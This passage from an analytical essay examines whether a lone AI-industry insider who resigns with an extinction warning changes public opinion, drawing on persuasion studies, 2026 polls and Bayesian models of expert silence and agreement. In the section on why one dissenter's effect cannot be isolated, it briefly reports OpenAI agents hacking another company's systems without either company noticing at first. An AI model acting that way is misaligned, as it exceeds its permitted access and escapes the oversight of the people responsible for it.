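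The study supports that conclusion less strongly than its title suggests. Participants gave their opinion of the crops before they rated the arguments, so those who already favoured the crops may have rated the arguments generously. They also rated whether an argument had "helped me feel confident about GM crops", which is hard to distinguish from the opinion that the rating was meant to explain. Unlike the first video, the conversion videos raised and answered objections, and an ordinary advocate who did the same might have been just as convincing. Also, 54% of people who saw the first video said that Lynas had changed his mind, so the study did not clearly compare a convert with a lifelong supporter.

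The overall effect was also small. Combining the study's coefficients gives a shift in attitudes of about 0.08 points for the short conversion video and 0.13 for the long one, on a scale with a standard deviation of 0.75.

Two studies of COVID-19 vaccination found that converts do better than one-sided advocates, but they found different explanations. In *Facing the Strain* (2023), the speaker's credibility explained the effect on the most hesitant people's attitudes. In *Re-Routing Persuasion* (Conlin, Kumble and colleagues, 2024), converts improved unvaccinated adults' attitudes to the vaccine but did not directly reduce their resistance to having it. The effect was explained by people's sense that the speaker was like them, not by the strength of the arguments. Because three studies support three different explanations, it is safer to believe that converts have some advantage than to believe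 any one explanation of it.

The cleanest comparison comes from a much older study, *The convert as a credible communicator* (Levine and Valle, 1975). People judged a message against drinking that they believed came from either a reformed drinker or a lifelong teetotaller. In one version the wording was identical, and people still found the reformed drinker more persuasive. They gave higher ratings when the speaker's past drinking had been extreme than when it had resembled their own, and when the message was personal. These ratings don't show whether anyone drank less.

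The reformed drinker is also a better parallel than Lynas for someone who warns about AI, because Lynas decided that a technology was safer than he had thought. If the result carries over to AI, the engineer's history of building it is another advantage over the activist. Saying "I helped build this" may embarrass the engineer, but it could be the most persuasive part of the speech.

### Does resigning persuade people?

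Leaving a well-paid job usually involves a sacrifice that changing one's mind may not. Lyons and colleagues describe a 1973 experiment by Donald Dutton that comes close to testing whether such a sacrifice affects how audiences respond. His "maverick" speakers had abandoned a comfortable career, apparently on principle. Audiences trusted these speakers more than speakers who delivered their organisation's official line, and changed their opinions more after hearing them.

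That is encouraging for someone like Coxon, but the maverick, unlike the loyal speaker, had both left the organisation and disagreed with it. An employee who disagreed and stayed might have been equally persuasive. In research on politicians, which Lyons and colleagues also cite, people found those who damaged their own party more credible than those who followed the party line, usually regardless of the listener's own politics. Those politicians had kept their jobs, so contradicting one's own side may account for much of the effect that people attribute to quitting.

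Lynas's videos can't settle the question, because he had risked his standing among environmentalists but had not visibly given up any money. They do suggest that credibility may matter less than argument strength. Attitudes to the crops were only 0.05 points more favourable for each extra point of credibility, compared with 0.53 for each extra point of argument strength. The 0.05 figure probably understates the importance of credibility, since people who trust a speaker are also likely to think better of the speaker's arguments.

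Lyons and colleagues measured credibility by averaging ratings of sincerity, honesty, trustworthiness, reliability, accuracy and expertise. A resignation may not raise all of these equally. Giving up a salary could easily make an engineer seem more sincere, but it has no obvious bearing on whether the engineer's forecast is accurate. An audience that already thinks the engineer is sincere but mistaken may therefore learn little from the resignation.

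Listeners also have to decide why the person left. In 2013, Reich and Tormala argued that people who contradict their earlier views become more persuasive when listeners attribute the change to new information or further thought. A departing engineer can provide that explanation by describing the test result that changed their mind. If the engineer only announces a resignation, listeners may suppose the reason was a missed promotion or a better offer. Lyons and colleagues looked for the effect Reich and Tormala described with Lynas and did not find it, so it is plausible but unproven that giving such an explanation makes a dissenter more persuasive.

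Rios and Ingraffia found that people are more forgiving of a "whistle-blower" than of a "leaker", but they may forgive someone without believing them. Converts start with goodwill but can lose it. Columbia Business School's *Former Skeptics Can Be Your Best Spokespeople* warns that those who attack their old group too much become less credible, and advises them to keep some of their original identity. An engineer could do this by continuing to speak as someone who loves building AI and wants it to go well.

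### Warnings as advertising

A more cynical listener may suspect that companies talk of catastrophe to sell AI. A company that says its models might one day overpower humanity is also saying that they are extremely powerful, which may appeal to investors and customers. On this view, the warning serves the company's interest even though it seems to go against it, so the company deserves no extra credit for candour.

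The suspicion that a warning is a sales pitch fits an executive better than an engineer who has resigned. The executive still profits from the company's success and can keep building the product while warning about it. But a company that talks about extinction also invites regulation and lawsuits, so this would be a risky sales pitch even for an executive. The engineer has given up a salary, but might still gain if they own shares and the warning makes the company look more powerful.

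Some of the AI experiments are compatible with the idea that warnings about AI also advertise it. In Hoes and Gilardi's studies, the catastrophe headlines had their most consistent effect on how capable of causing catastrophe people thought AI was. Seeing AI as more powerful might make people keener to use or invest in it, but the researchers did not ask whether it did. In the first round of Engagious' dial tests, conservatives were unconvinced by three executives' warnings, perhaps because they suspected a sales pitch or just disliked the executives.

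Viscusi's participants gave extra weight to high estimates of risk from both industry and government, so people don't always discount an alarming figure just because it comes from a company. But companies rarely gain by exaggerating an environmental risk, whereas an AI company might gain by exaggerating how powerful its models are.

Researchers could test this directly by attributing the same warning to a chief executive, a current engineer, an engineer who resigned but kept their shares, and one who resigned and gave them up. They would need to ask separately how dangerous and how impressive the AI seemed. A sincere resignation might raise both ratings, because people could conclude that any system frightening enough to make its own engineers quit must be very capable.

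## What happened to public opinion after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic?

Coxon's resignation drew a great deal of attention, but polls show little sign that it changed what Americans believe about AI. Reuters/Ipsos and Quinnipiac each repeated a question from earlier in the year, and chance could easily explain any change in the answers. Neither question was about extinction, though, so these polls could have missed a change in people's views on that. A colleague and several chief executives also spoke out within days, so even a large shift would have been hard to attribute to Coxon alone.

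### From a post to a national argument

On 8 September 2026 (9 September in some accounts), Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, where he worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. He accused both of racing to build AI that improves itself until it far exceeds human ability.

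Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon's argument was more specific than that summary suggests. Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. He thought researchers who could see the danger carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. He also thought private companies should not make such a decision alone.

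The colleague who then put the risk above 10% was Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment, which aims to get AI systems to do what people intend. He replied the next day that Coxon was "correct" and that his own estimate covered the next decade. According to Stanciuc, Hubinger added that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

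Coxon had a senior ally, Hubinger, within about a day. In Asch's experiments, a single ally removed most of the majority's effect. Hubinger doesn't seem to have needed persuading, since he wrote that people at Anthropic "really do earnestly believe" AI could kill everyone. The resignation may have affected how openly he spoke more than what he thought.

By 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published a long essay calling on the leading American AI companies to cooperate on slowing down. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed the idea, according to Futurism's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026). The timing is weak evidence that Coxon's resignation prompted any of this, because Amodei could well have begun a long essay on such a delicate subject before Coxon resigned.

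Other responses were hostile. On 14 September President Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. Lambert (2026) reports in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* that some people in the AI world attacked Coxon himself, using details of his account and his personal circumstances. These attacks are a clear case of derogation, because those details have no bearing on whether AI is dangerous.

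Lambert, an AI researcher, defended Coxon as sincere but rejected the warning. He thinks complete extinction is too unlikely to be worth discussing. He also complains that people at the leading companies, Anthropic especially, work with a "religious energy" that distorts their forecasts. Another Anthropic researcher's endorsement will not make Coxon's warning more convincing to a listener who agrees with Lambert.

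### Attention and belief

A warning can draw more attention to an issue without changing what people believe about it. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters taken between 29 May and 3 June, before Coxon resigned. In that poll, 27% said that human extinction because of AI was likely, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues.

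The 25% in that title are the voters who thought extinction likely but didn't put AI in their top two issues. That leaves about 2% of voters who thought extinction likely and did put AI in their top two, or roughly 7% of the people who expected extinction. Among everyone else, about 5% put AI in their top two. Because these figures are rounded, people who expected AI to wipe out humanity may have been no more likely than others to treat it as a leading political issue.

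A voter can care about AI and still rank two other issues above it, so "don't care" is too strong. A person may also think extinction is likely but far off, or see nothing a politician could do about it. Still, the result suggests that a dissenter could draw on widespread public belief in the risk, but that the public paid it very little attention.

Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, compares AI with abortion. Polls before the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* showed that the decision would be unpopular, but not how much it would hurt Republicans once it happened. His colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worries that only a crisis would make AI salient.

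Attention rose after Coxon resigned, although a resignation is a much smaller event than a crisis. Two days after the post, Lambert thought that discussion of extinction had already spread further than experienced commentators would have predicted. By 20 September, 69% of Americans said they had followed news about AI companies calling for slower development and more oversight, according to the Reuters article *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026). But that figure measures the reach of the executives' calls, and many of those people may never have heard of Coxon.

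No later poll appears to have repeated The Argument's question about voters' top issues, so we can't say how many people began to treat AI as a priority, or for how long.

### Questions asked before and after

Reuters/Ipsos asked the same question before and after the resignation, on whether AI's impact on society is positive or negative. In August, 36% said negative, compared with 39% in a four-day poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September. That was the highest share since Reuters/Ipsos began asking the question in March.

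The September figure has a margin of error of 3 points. If the August poll was about the same size, the margin of error for the change between the two polls is about 4.2 points, so the true change could be anything from a fall of about one point to a rise of about seven. If nobody's view had changed, a gap of at least three points would appear by chance about one time in six.

The poll is weak evidence that opinion changed, and Reuters' headline about a "new high" overstates it. But opinion may still have changed, because the poll can't rule out a rise of five or six points, which would be substantial for a single month.

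In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, 53% said AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. The pollsters describe this as "little changed" since March. Quinnipiac's earlier release put the March figure at 55%, up from 44% in April 2025. The share expecting more harm therefore rose 11 points in less than a year before Coxon resigned, and did not rise further over the six months that included his resignation. With six months between the polls, though, opinion could have softened over the summer and hardened again in September.

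Both questions are also poor at detecting a change in beliefs about extinction. Coxon warned about systems that do not exist yet, so someone could read his post, become convinced that AI may kill everyone in the 2030s, and still report that AI does more good than harm in their daily life because it helps with their emails.

YouGov's headlines suggest that opinion moved more. It titled its article on an American poll of 18–21 September *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, and after the same run of warnings it published another titled *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*. Concern could have been rising for some time before those articles appeared, as it had in Quinnipiac's polls. In a May survey, Gallup (2026) found that 79% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next ten years, up from 73% in 2025.

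### How many Americans fear extinction?

Most of the September polls that dealt directly with human survival measured how concerned people were, not whether their concern had changed. The most widely reported was a Politico poll that the London firm Public First conducted online with 2,064 adults on 13–15 September. Respondents rated the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. According to the Express Tribune, 17% called it "almost certain", 20% called it significant and 26% called it moderate. News reports rounded the total of 63% to "about two-thirds". Another 22% saw a very small risk or none, according to Futurism.

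When Quinnipiac asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?", 38% said they were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned, a total of 73%. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, takes this to mean that 73% believe there is a risk. That is probably right, but the risk they believe in may be small. "Could potentially" includes a one-in-a-thousand chance, which might concern a sensible person.

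The share of worried Americans depends heavily on how much a question asks them to commit to:

| What respondents said | Share | Poll |
|---|---|---|
| AI destroying humanity is "almost certain" | 17% | Politico, September 2026 |
| Human extinction because of AI is likely | 27% | The Argument, May–June 2026 (registered voters) |
| The risk of AI destroying humanity is significant or almost certain | 37% | Politico, September 2026 |
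| The risk is at least moderate | 63% | Politico, September 2026 |
| Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% | Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 |

Comparing The Argument's 27% with Quinnipiac's 73% would misleadingly suggest that fear of extinction nearly tripled over the summer. A YouGov result from early 2026 is also a misleading baseline. YouGov found that 41% of Americans were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, but the question didn't mention AI, and some respondents may have been thinking of nuclear weapons.

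Roser leaves out polls of online panels that anyone can join, because they can be badly wrong. In one, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, but only 3% did when Pew asked a randomly recruited panel the same question. Quinnipiac calls random telephone numbers, so its 73% doesn't depend on who chooses to join an online panel.

People's answers about what to do also varied with the options each poll offered. Politico asked people to choose between pausing and continuing development, and 48% chose to pause while 31% chose to continue. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on 18 September, likewise reports that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, and that most worried about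 AI models acting on their own to harm people.

The public Coxon was addressing therefore did not find his fears absurd. But when Quinnipiac asked Americans to choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so.

About half of those in the Politico poll thought AI leaders who warned of human extinction believed what they were saying, while 26% thought they were marketing their products. Quinnipiac found that 74% had little or no trust in the same leaders. These results are compatible, because people can believe a chief executive who says the product is dangerous and still distrust that person for continuing to build it. Neither pollster asked about Coxon, who had left Anthropic, so we don't know whether people trusted him more.

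Later polls found similar views but don't show whether September's events had a lasting effect. In an AP-NORC poll released on 8 October, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). Ipsos surveyed 2,545 adults for ABC News and The Washington Post from 9 to 13 October. Roser reports that 17% called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% "extremely good".

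### Liberals moved and conservatives did not

One comparison does concern extinction, but it covers three years. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives had this fear in 2023. The share has since risen to 61% among liberals and barely changed among conservatives, at 44%. The 19-point rise among liberals is far larger than any change in the Reuters/Ipsos or Quinnipiac figures since March, but it could have happened at any time since 2023.

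Much of the gap between the parties probably opened before Coxon resigned. In June 2026, 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans told Pew that AI made them more concerned than excited. Trump has made AI development a priority, so some liberals may have become warier of AI because they oppose him. Others may have become warier just from following the news about it.

If a warning makes liberals more worried and conservatives less, the national average may hardly change even though many people have changed their minds. To detect this, pollsters would need to repeat the same question within each group.

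Trump's dismissal of AI risk doesn't seem to have persuaded all of his supporters. In the Politico poll, 60% of his voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, compared with 70% of Kamala Harris's voters. The "almost certain" answers were evenly split between the two groups. However, Trump made the "hoax" remark on the second of the poll's three days, so some respondents had already answered and many others wouldn't have heard it. In YouGov's poll of 18–21 September, after the remark, 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 53% of Democrats. Without an earlier result for the same question, we can't tell whether Trump influenced the low Republican figure.

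### Why the case can't isolate one dissenter

Even if the Reuters/Ipsos figure had risen by 20 points, it would be unclear how much of the rise was due to Coxon, because other people and events were pushing opinion the same way.

AI had been in the news all summer for alarming reasons. OpenAI's agents had hacked into another company's systems, and neither company noticed at first. Engagious told people about this in August, weeks before the resignation. More reports about the agents came out during the Politico poll. Quinnipiac introduced its September results by referring to "recent warnings about rogue AI agents" and did not mention a resignation.

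Coxon also had help from the start. He had arranged an exclusive story with The Wall Street Journal before he posted. On the same day, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who has warned about AI for years, appeared on Joe Rogan's popular podcast. Lambert suspects that Coxon told AI safety groups about his plans in advance and asked them to spread the word, which Lambert describes as normal practice. He doesn't think it was a political campaign or that anyone involved expected the post to reach so many people.

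Then Hubinger agreed with Coxon, and Amodei, Musk and Altman called for a slowdown. By the time Public First started its poll on 13 September, a respondent could have heard the warning from a researcher who had quit, a researcher who had stayed, and the heads of three rival companies. Laboratory experiments on minority influence control how many supporters the dissenter has, if any, which was impossible here.

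Researchers might still learn something from a survey that happened to be interviewing people every day that week. They could compare people who answered on 7 September with similar people who answered on 9 September, before Amodei's essay. Even this would measure the combined effect of Coxon, Hubinger, Kokotajlo and the press. Hubinger replied so quickly that Coxon was publicly alone for hardly any time.

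Comparing survey respondents who had heard of Coxon with those who hadn't would be easier but less informative. People who already worry about AI are more likely to read about a researcher who resigned over it, so the group that had heard of Coxon would be more worried even if the resignation had no effect on them.

### Hinton and the OpenAI departures

Others had left AI companies with warnings before Coxon. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern AI possible, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024. Jan Leike, who co-led its team on controlling superintelligent AI, followed in May and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

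Pew Research Center (2026) has used the same question throughout, asking Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited.

| When Pew asked | More concerned than excited |
|---|---|
| December 2022 | 38% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% |
| August 2024 | 51% |
| June 2025 | 50% |
| June 2026 | 52% |

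The only large change came in the period that included Hinton's departure. But ChatGPT had come out less than three weeks before the December 2022 survey, and hundreds of millions of people were learning what it could do. OpenAI released the much more capable GPT-4 in March 2023. In the month Hinton left Google, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed a statement on the risk of extinction. Hinton was far better known than Coxon, but it is similarly hard to separate the effect of his departure from the effects of everything else happening at the time.

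The OpenAI departures make a cleaner comparison because no comparable change in public awareness of AI came with them. Concern was 52% the summer before and 51% the summer after, so the departures had no visible effect on answers to this question.

Pew's question may be rather insensitive to changes in opinion, though. It includes a middle answer, which 37% chose in 2026, and people who had become more worried might have stayed in that category. Concern rose by only two points on Pew's question between June 2025 and June 2026. Over much of the same period, the share expecting more harm than good rose by 11 points on Quinnipiac's question, which has no such middle answer.

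Lambert argues that Coxon's warning spread when earlier ones had not because the audience had changed. He compares the earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground. By September 2026, he writes, the OpenAI incident and AI's breakthroughs in mathematics had made people receptive enough for a fairly ordinary resignation to draw a wide response. This fits the threshold models, in which the same first speaker can set off a cascade in one crowd and be ignored in another. But Lambert was explaining a success after the fact, and nobody seems to have measured how receptive people were beforehand.

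## How far should one dissenting expert move a listener's belief?

How far a lone warning should move a listener's belief depends largely on how many of the warner's colleagues were free to speak but stayed silent. In the example below, the same warning can raise a listener's estimate of the risk from 10% to 36% or cut it almost to zero, depending on that number. A large majority of experts also deserves less weight if its members copied one another or relied on the same evidence.

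### One warning from a company of 200

Bayes' rule is the standard way to work out how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. In its odds form, it is

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if a claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. A probability of 10% is the same as odds of 1 to 9.

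Suppose 200 people at an AI company know its systems well. A listener thinks there is a 10% chance that the systems carry a high risk of catastrophe and a 90% chance that the risk is low. Each insider would independently warn the public with probability 5% if the risk is high and 1% if it is low. In this illustrative example, how far a warning should move the listener's belief depends heavily on how the listener came to hear it.

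If the listener picked one insider beforehand, such as an old friend from university, and that person warns, the likelihood ratio is 5% ÷ 1%, or 5. The odds rise from 1/9 to 5/9, which is a probability of 36%.

Most people hear a warning because it made the news, and a warning from any of the other 199 experts would have made the news too. If the listener learns only that somebody warned, the evidence is weak, because somebody would probably have warned even if the risk were low. The chance of at least one warning is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 87%, if the risk is low, and almost 100% if it is high. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1.15, so the listener's belief that the risk is high should rise from 10% to about 11%.

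Now suppose the listener learns that exactly one insider warned, although all 200 were free to. The ratio becomes

5 × (0.95/0.99)¹⁹⁹ ≈ 0.0014

and the probability of high risk falls to 0.015%, or about 1 in 6,600. It seems odd that a warning should leave anyone so reassured. But if the risk were high, about ten insiders should have warned, and if it were low, about two. The one warning still counts towards high risk. Each of the 199 silences counts slightly against it, and together they count for far more.

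If only ten insiders were free to speak, the silence of the other nine counts against the warning. The likelihood ratio is then about 3.4, and the probability rises to 28%.

| What the listener learns | Likelihood ratio | Probability of high risk afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| An insider picked beforehand warned | 5 | 36% |
| Exactly one of ten who were free to speak warned | 3.4 | 28% |
| At least one of 200 warned | 1.15 | 11% |
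| Exactly one of 40 who were free to speak warned | 1.0 | 10% |
| Exactly one of 200 who were free to speak warned | 0.0014 | 0.015% |

The other experts' silence therefore matters as much as the warning, so someone who reports only that "an insider has spoken out" leaves out about half of the relevant information.

The result is also too sensitive to small changes in the number of warnings. Five warnings from the 200 would leave the listener's probability at 10%, while seven would raise it to 75%. This happens because the example treats each insider's decision as independent, but in a real company many people may keep quiet for the same reason.

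### What keeps insiders silent

Silence is evidence of safety only if worried people would have spoken. A contract may forbid them to criticise the company, or they may own shares that would lose value after a public warning. They may think that nobody else is worried, or be waiting for a few others to speak first, as in Granovetter's threshold model. Others may agree with the warning but keep working because of the competition, as Coxon suggested.

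A listener seldom knows how many insiders were free to speak. If it is equally likely that all 200 could speak or that only ten could, exactly one warning leaves the probability at about 9%, close to where it began. Even a 10% chance that only ten were free to speak leaves it at 1.4%, about ninety times higher than 0.015%. A listener can therefore rely on that very reassuring lower figure only if they are nearly certain that the silent insiders could have spoken.

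Silence might even be a bad sign, because a company that knows its systems are dangerous has more reason to enforce secrecy. A listener who discovers unusually strict rules about speaking in public could reasonably become more worried.

However, a dissenter's supporters can attribute any amount of silence from colleagues to fear, and then that silence could never count against the warning. The views of people who had little to lose are better evidence. If an anonymous staff survey finds hardly any concern, or if former employees with no shares and no restrictive contracts are unworried, that should count heavily against the warning.

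Hubinger publicly supported Coxon, and other employees had signed a milder statement in July, so Coxon's colleagues were not all silent. A listener will misjudge the evidence by counting only Coxon, or by counting every signatory as someone who warned of extinction.

### What a sacrifice adds

Whether a resignation persuades people is a separate question from whether it should. A personal sacrifice such as resigning is useful evidence if people who believe the warning are much more likely to make that sacrifice than people who don't.

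Suppose an insider becomes convinced of the danger with probability 20% if the risk is high and 5% if it is low. A quarter of convinced insiders post a warning online, as do 1% of the others, who want attention or bear a grudge. An insider picked beforehand would then post with probability 5.8% if the risk is high and 2.2% if it is low, a ratio of 2.6. If only convinced insiders would resign and give up their shares, the ratio for a resignation is 20% ÷ 5%, or 4.

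In this example, no sacrifice, however large, could raise the ratio above 4, because a sacrifice can only show that the insider is sincere, and sincere insiders are sometimes wrong.

A lone resignation can also be much better evidence than a lone online warning because other insiders' failure to resign is only weak evidence against the risk. Suppose only one in a hundred insiders who were convinced the risk is high would resign. If exactly one of the 200 resigns, the likelihood ratio is about 3, and the listener's belief should rise from 10% to 25%. If exactly one of the 200 posts a warning online, the belief should fall below 0.02%, because posting is easy and many more would have posted if the risk were high.

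### When experts copy one another

A manager could answer the engineer's warning by pointing out that hundreds of experts disagree. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, explained why their number may be weak evidence. If followers believe whatever their guru believes, someone who already knows the guru's opinion learns nothing from theirs. Similarly, hearing a rumour from four people makes it no more credible than hearing it from one if all four got it from the same place.

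Goldman's proof uses likelihood ratios. Suppose one insider, whom the listener picked beforehand, has warned, and a second then agrees. The combined ratio is the ratio for the first warning, multiplied by

(chance that the second agrees with the first if the risk is high) ÷ (chance that the second agrees with the first if the risk is low)

A blind follower repeats the first insider's warning 100% of the time whether the risk is high or low, so the second warning multiplies the ratio by 1 and adds no evidence. The same is true of someone who repeats the warning 80% of the time in both cases.

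If the second insider would agree 80% of the time when the risk is high but only 40% when it is low, that agreement doubles the combined ratio from 5 to 10, and the listener should put the chance that the risk is high at 53%. Two independent warnings would have raised the ratio to 25 and the chance to 74%. Goldman describes two ways a second opinion can deserve extra weight. The second expert might have reached it by another route, such as a separate experiment, or might have heard the first expert's reasons and looked hard for flaws in them.

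Hubinger's support for Coxon probably deserves some extra weight because he gave his own estimate. But the two worked at the same company and had presumably read many of the same arguments, so a listener shouldn't treat their views as fully independent.

David Coady, in *When experts disagree*, objects that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that Goldman's formal argument depends on an illegitimate assumption. Jennifer Lackey went further in 2013 and argued that dependent opinions do tend to provide extra support. Barnett, in *Belief Dependence*, discusses her argument using an example in which Chad copies Beth's answer on a logic exam. If Chad first checked Beth's working, or satisfied himself that she is good at logic, his agreement seems to make her answer more likely to be right. If he copied blindly, Lackey thinks we can dismiss him as irrational without any principle about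 dependence.

Barnett accepts that Chad's agreement can count, but only if it wasn't certain in advance. If Chad might have caught a mistake, his agreement is evidence that there wasn't one. But if he never changes an answer he copies, his agreement gives no evidence to an observer who knows this.

People can be sensible and still duplicate one another, so irrationality can't be the whole explanation. In another of Barnett's examples, one person judges the sex of a chicken from its head movements and says it is female. Millions of others judge from its strut and say it is male. Each method is right 90% of the time, and nobody misapplies it. An onlooker should consider the two answers equally likely, because the millions have in effect reported one observation. Similarly, if a thousand engineers call a system safe because it passed the same test, one engineer who calls it unsafe based on a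 different but equally reliable test may deserve as much weight as all of them.

The same reasoning limits what a habitual dissenter can add. Barnett notes Katia Vavova's similar suggestion that a dissenting opinion matters to the extent that it is surprising. If everyone could have predicted that a well-known pessimist would condemn the latest model, the condemnation by itself gives listeners little new information. Condemnation from someone who had defended every earlier model is more informative.

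### Herding

Experts can repeat one another even when each behaves sensibly. Suppose ten engineers each run a private test that is right 70% of the time, and all initially think a system is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. They give their verdicts in turn, and the first two say "safe". The third engineer's test says "dangerous", but that is one result against two, so the sensible verdict is still "safe". The fourth knows that the third would have said "safe" either way, so that verdict adds no evidence. The fourth is therefore in the same position as the third and says "safe" whatever the test shows, as do all the others. Economists call this an information cascade.

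An outsider hears ten experts agree, but only the first two verdicts give any information about the tests. Those two verdicts together multiply the odds of safety by (7/3)², or about 5.4. If ten separate tests had all come back "safe", they would have multiplied the odds by (7/3)¹⁰, or nearly 4,800.

The group needs someone to dissent. If the tenth engineer disregards the others' verdicts and reports that their own test indicates danger, the probability that the system is safe should fall from 84% to 70%. That one report is more informative than the seven verdicts before it. Dellsén, in *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy*, similarly argues that experts should judge the evidence for themselves, even though the rest of us are often right to defer.

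### How many experts is a hundred experts?

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones. If *n* equally accurate experts give estimates, and *r* is the correlation between any two experts' errors, they are worth

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent experts. With a correlation of 0.3, a hundred experts are worth 100 ÷ 30.7, or about 3.3. Recruiting more would hardly help, because the total can never exceed 1/*r*. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) finds the same ceiling for experts who give probabilities, and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) applies it to panels of AI models that act as judges.

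Actual correlations between experts can be much higher than 0.3. In *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, Broomell and Budescu cite studies that found correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. At a correlation of 0.8, a group of experts of any size would provide no more information than 1.25 independent experts.

But these figures probably overstate how redundant experts are. They are correlations between experts' judgements, whereas the formula uses the correlation between their errors. Good experts will agree fairly often just because they are right. Two people who each answer five out of six yes-or-no questions correctly will agree 72% of the time even if their errors are independent. We can't measure the correlation between AI researchers' errors about catastrophe, because we don't yet know who is wrong.

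Under the formula, a dissenter can add more to the group than another typical expert would. A 101st expert of the usual sort increases the worth of the hundred by less than a thousandth of an expert, while an equally accurate one whose errors are unrelated to theirs increases it by a whole expert. Broomell and Budescu describe a 1978 analysis by Robin Hogarth which similarly found that adding an expert who differs from the group can be better than adding the one with the best individual record.

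Being different is no use without accuracy, of course. An astrologer's errors are also unrelated to those of machine learning researchers.

### Disagreement between equals

The dissenting engineer's colleagues are experts themselves, so they have to weigh the warning against their own judgement. Philosophers call two people epistemic peers if they have the same evidence and are equally good at assessing it. According to the equal-weight view, you should give a peer's conclusion as much weight as your own.

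David Christensen's best-known example, which Jehle and Fitelson (2009) quote, is about a restaurant bill. Two friends who are equally good at arithmetic work out everyone's share in their heads, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. Neither has good reason to assume the other made the mistake, so both should become much less confident in their answers.

In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Adam Elga (2006) argues that it is absurd to reject the view that a peer's opinion deserves as much weight as your own. Suppose you favoured your own answer whenever you and a peer disagreed. After enough disagreements, you would conclude that you had been right more often and were therefore the better judge, without having checked any of the answers.

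If the ten engineers on a team are peers, and nine put the risk at 1% while the dissenter puts it at 50%, a simple average gives 5.9%. The nine should then raise their estimate almost sixfold, by 4.9 percentage points, and the dissenter should lower theirs by about 44 points.

Real disputants rarely split the difference. In the Forecasting Research Institute's eight-week collaboration, doing so would have brought both sides' medians to about 12.5%, but neither came close. Participants may have decided that their opponents were not peers on this question because the two sides disagreed about so much else.

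The philosopher Thomas Kelly objects to the equal-weight view in *Peer Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence* (2010). Suppose two engineers study the same test results, which support a 10% risk. One correctly says 10%, and the other misreads them and says 50%. If they give both opinions equal weight, both should move to 30%. Kelly thinks this ignores the test results. In his view, the engineers should consider the results as well as the two opinions, so their answer should be below 30%.

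Kelly seems right that the test results still matter after somebody misreads them. But his view is hard to follow in practice, because the engineer who misread them feels just as sure as the one who read them correctly. *A Defense of the (Almost) Equal Weight View* calls his challenge ingenious but still concludes that equal weight, "or something in the neighborhood", must be correct. For a real team, the obvious remedy is to go through the results again together.

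The equal-weight view has other difficulties. Weatherson (2013) points out in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise* that some philosophers reject the view, so anyone who accepts it would have to become less confident of it. Jehle and Fitelson show how hard it is to state the view precisely. Suppose two peers agree that two accidents are unrelated, but one gives each a 10% chance and the other gives each 50%. The average for each accident is 30%, so the chance of both should be 9%. But the peers' own figures for both accidents are 1% and 25%, which average 13%. If they average all their figures, they end up treating the accidents as related, which neither of them believes.

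*More hope for conciliationism* maintains that a carefully stated version of conciliationism survives the main objections. Even critics can accept that a competent colleague's disagreement is some reason to check one's own reasoning, though most dissenters don't get listeners to do even that.

### When dissent strengthens a consensus

A few dissenters can be a reason to trust the majority. Dellsén (2021), in *Consensus versus Unanimity*, argues that for a layperson, broad agreement with some dissent is often stronger evidence than complete agreement. In the example of the 200 insiders, there is only a 13% chance that all of them would stay silent if they were free to speak, even if the risk were low. If none of them has ever voiced criticism, a listener should begin to suspect that they aren't free to. One critic who speaks up and keeps their job makes the others' reassurance more believable.

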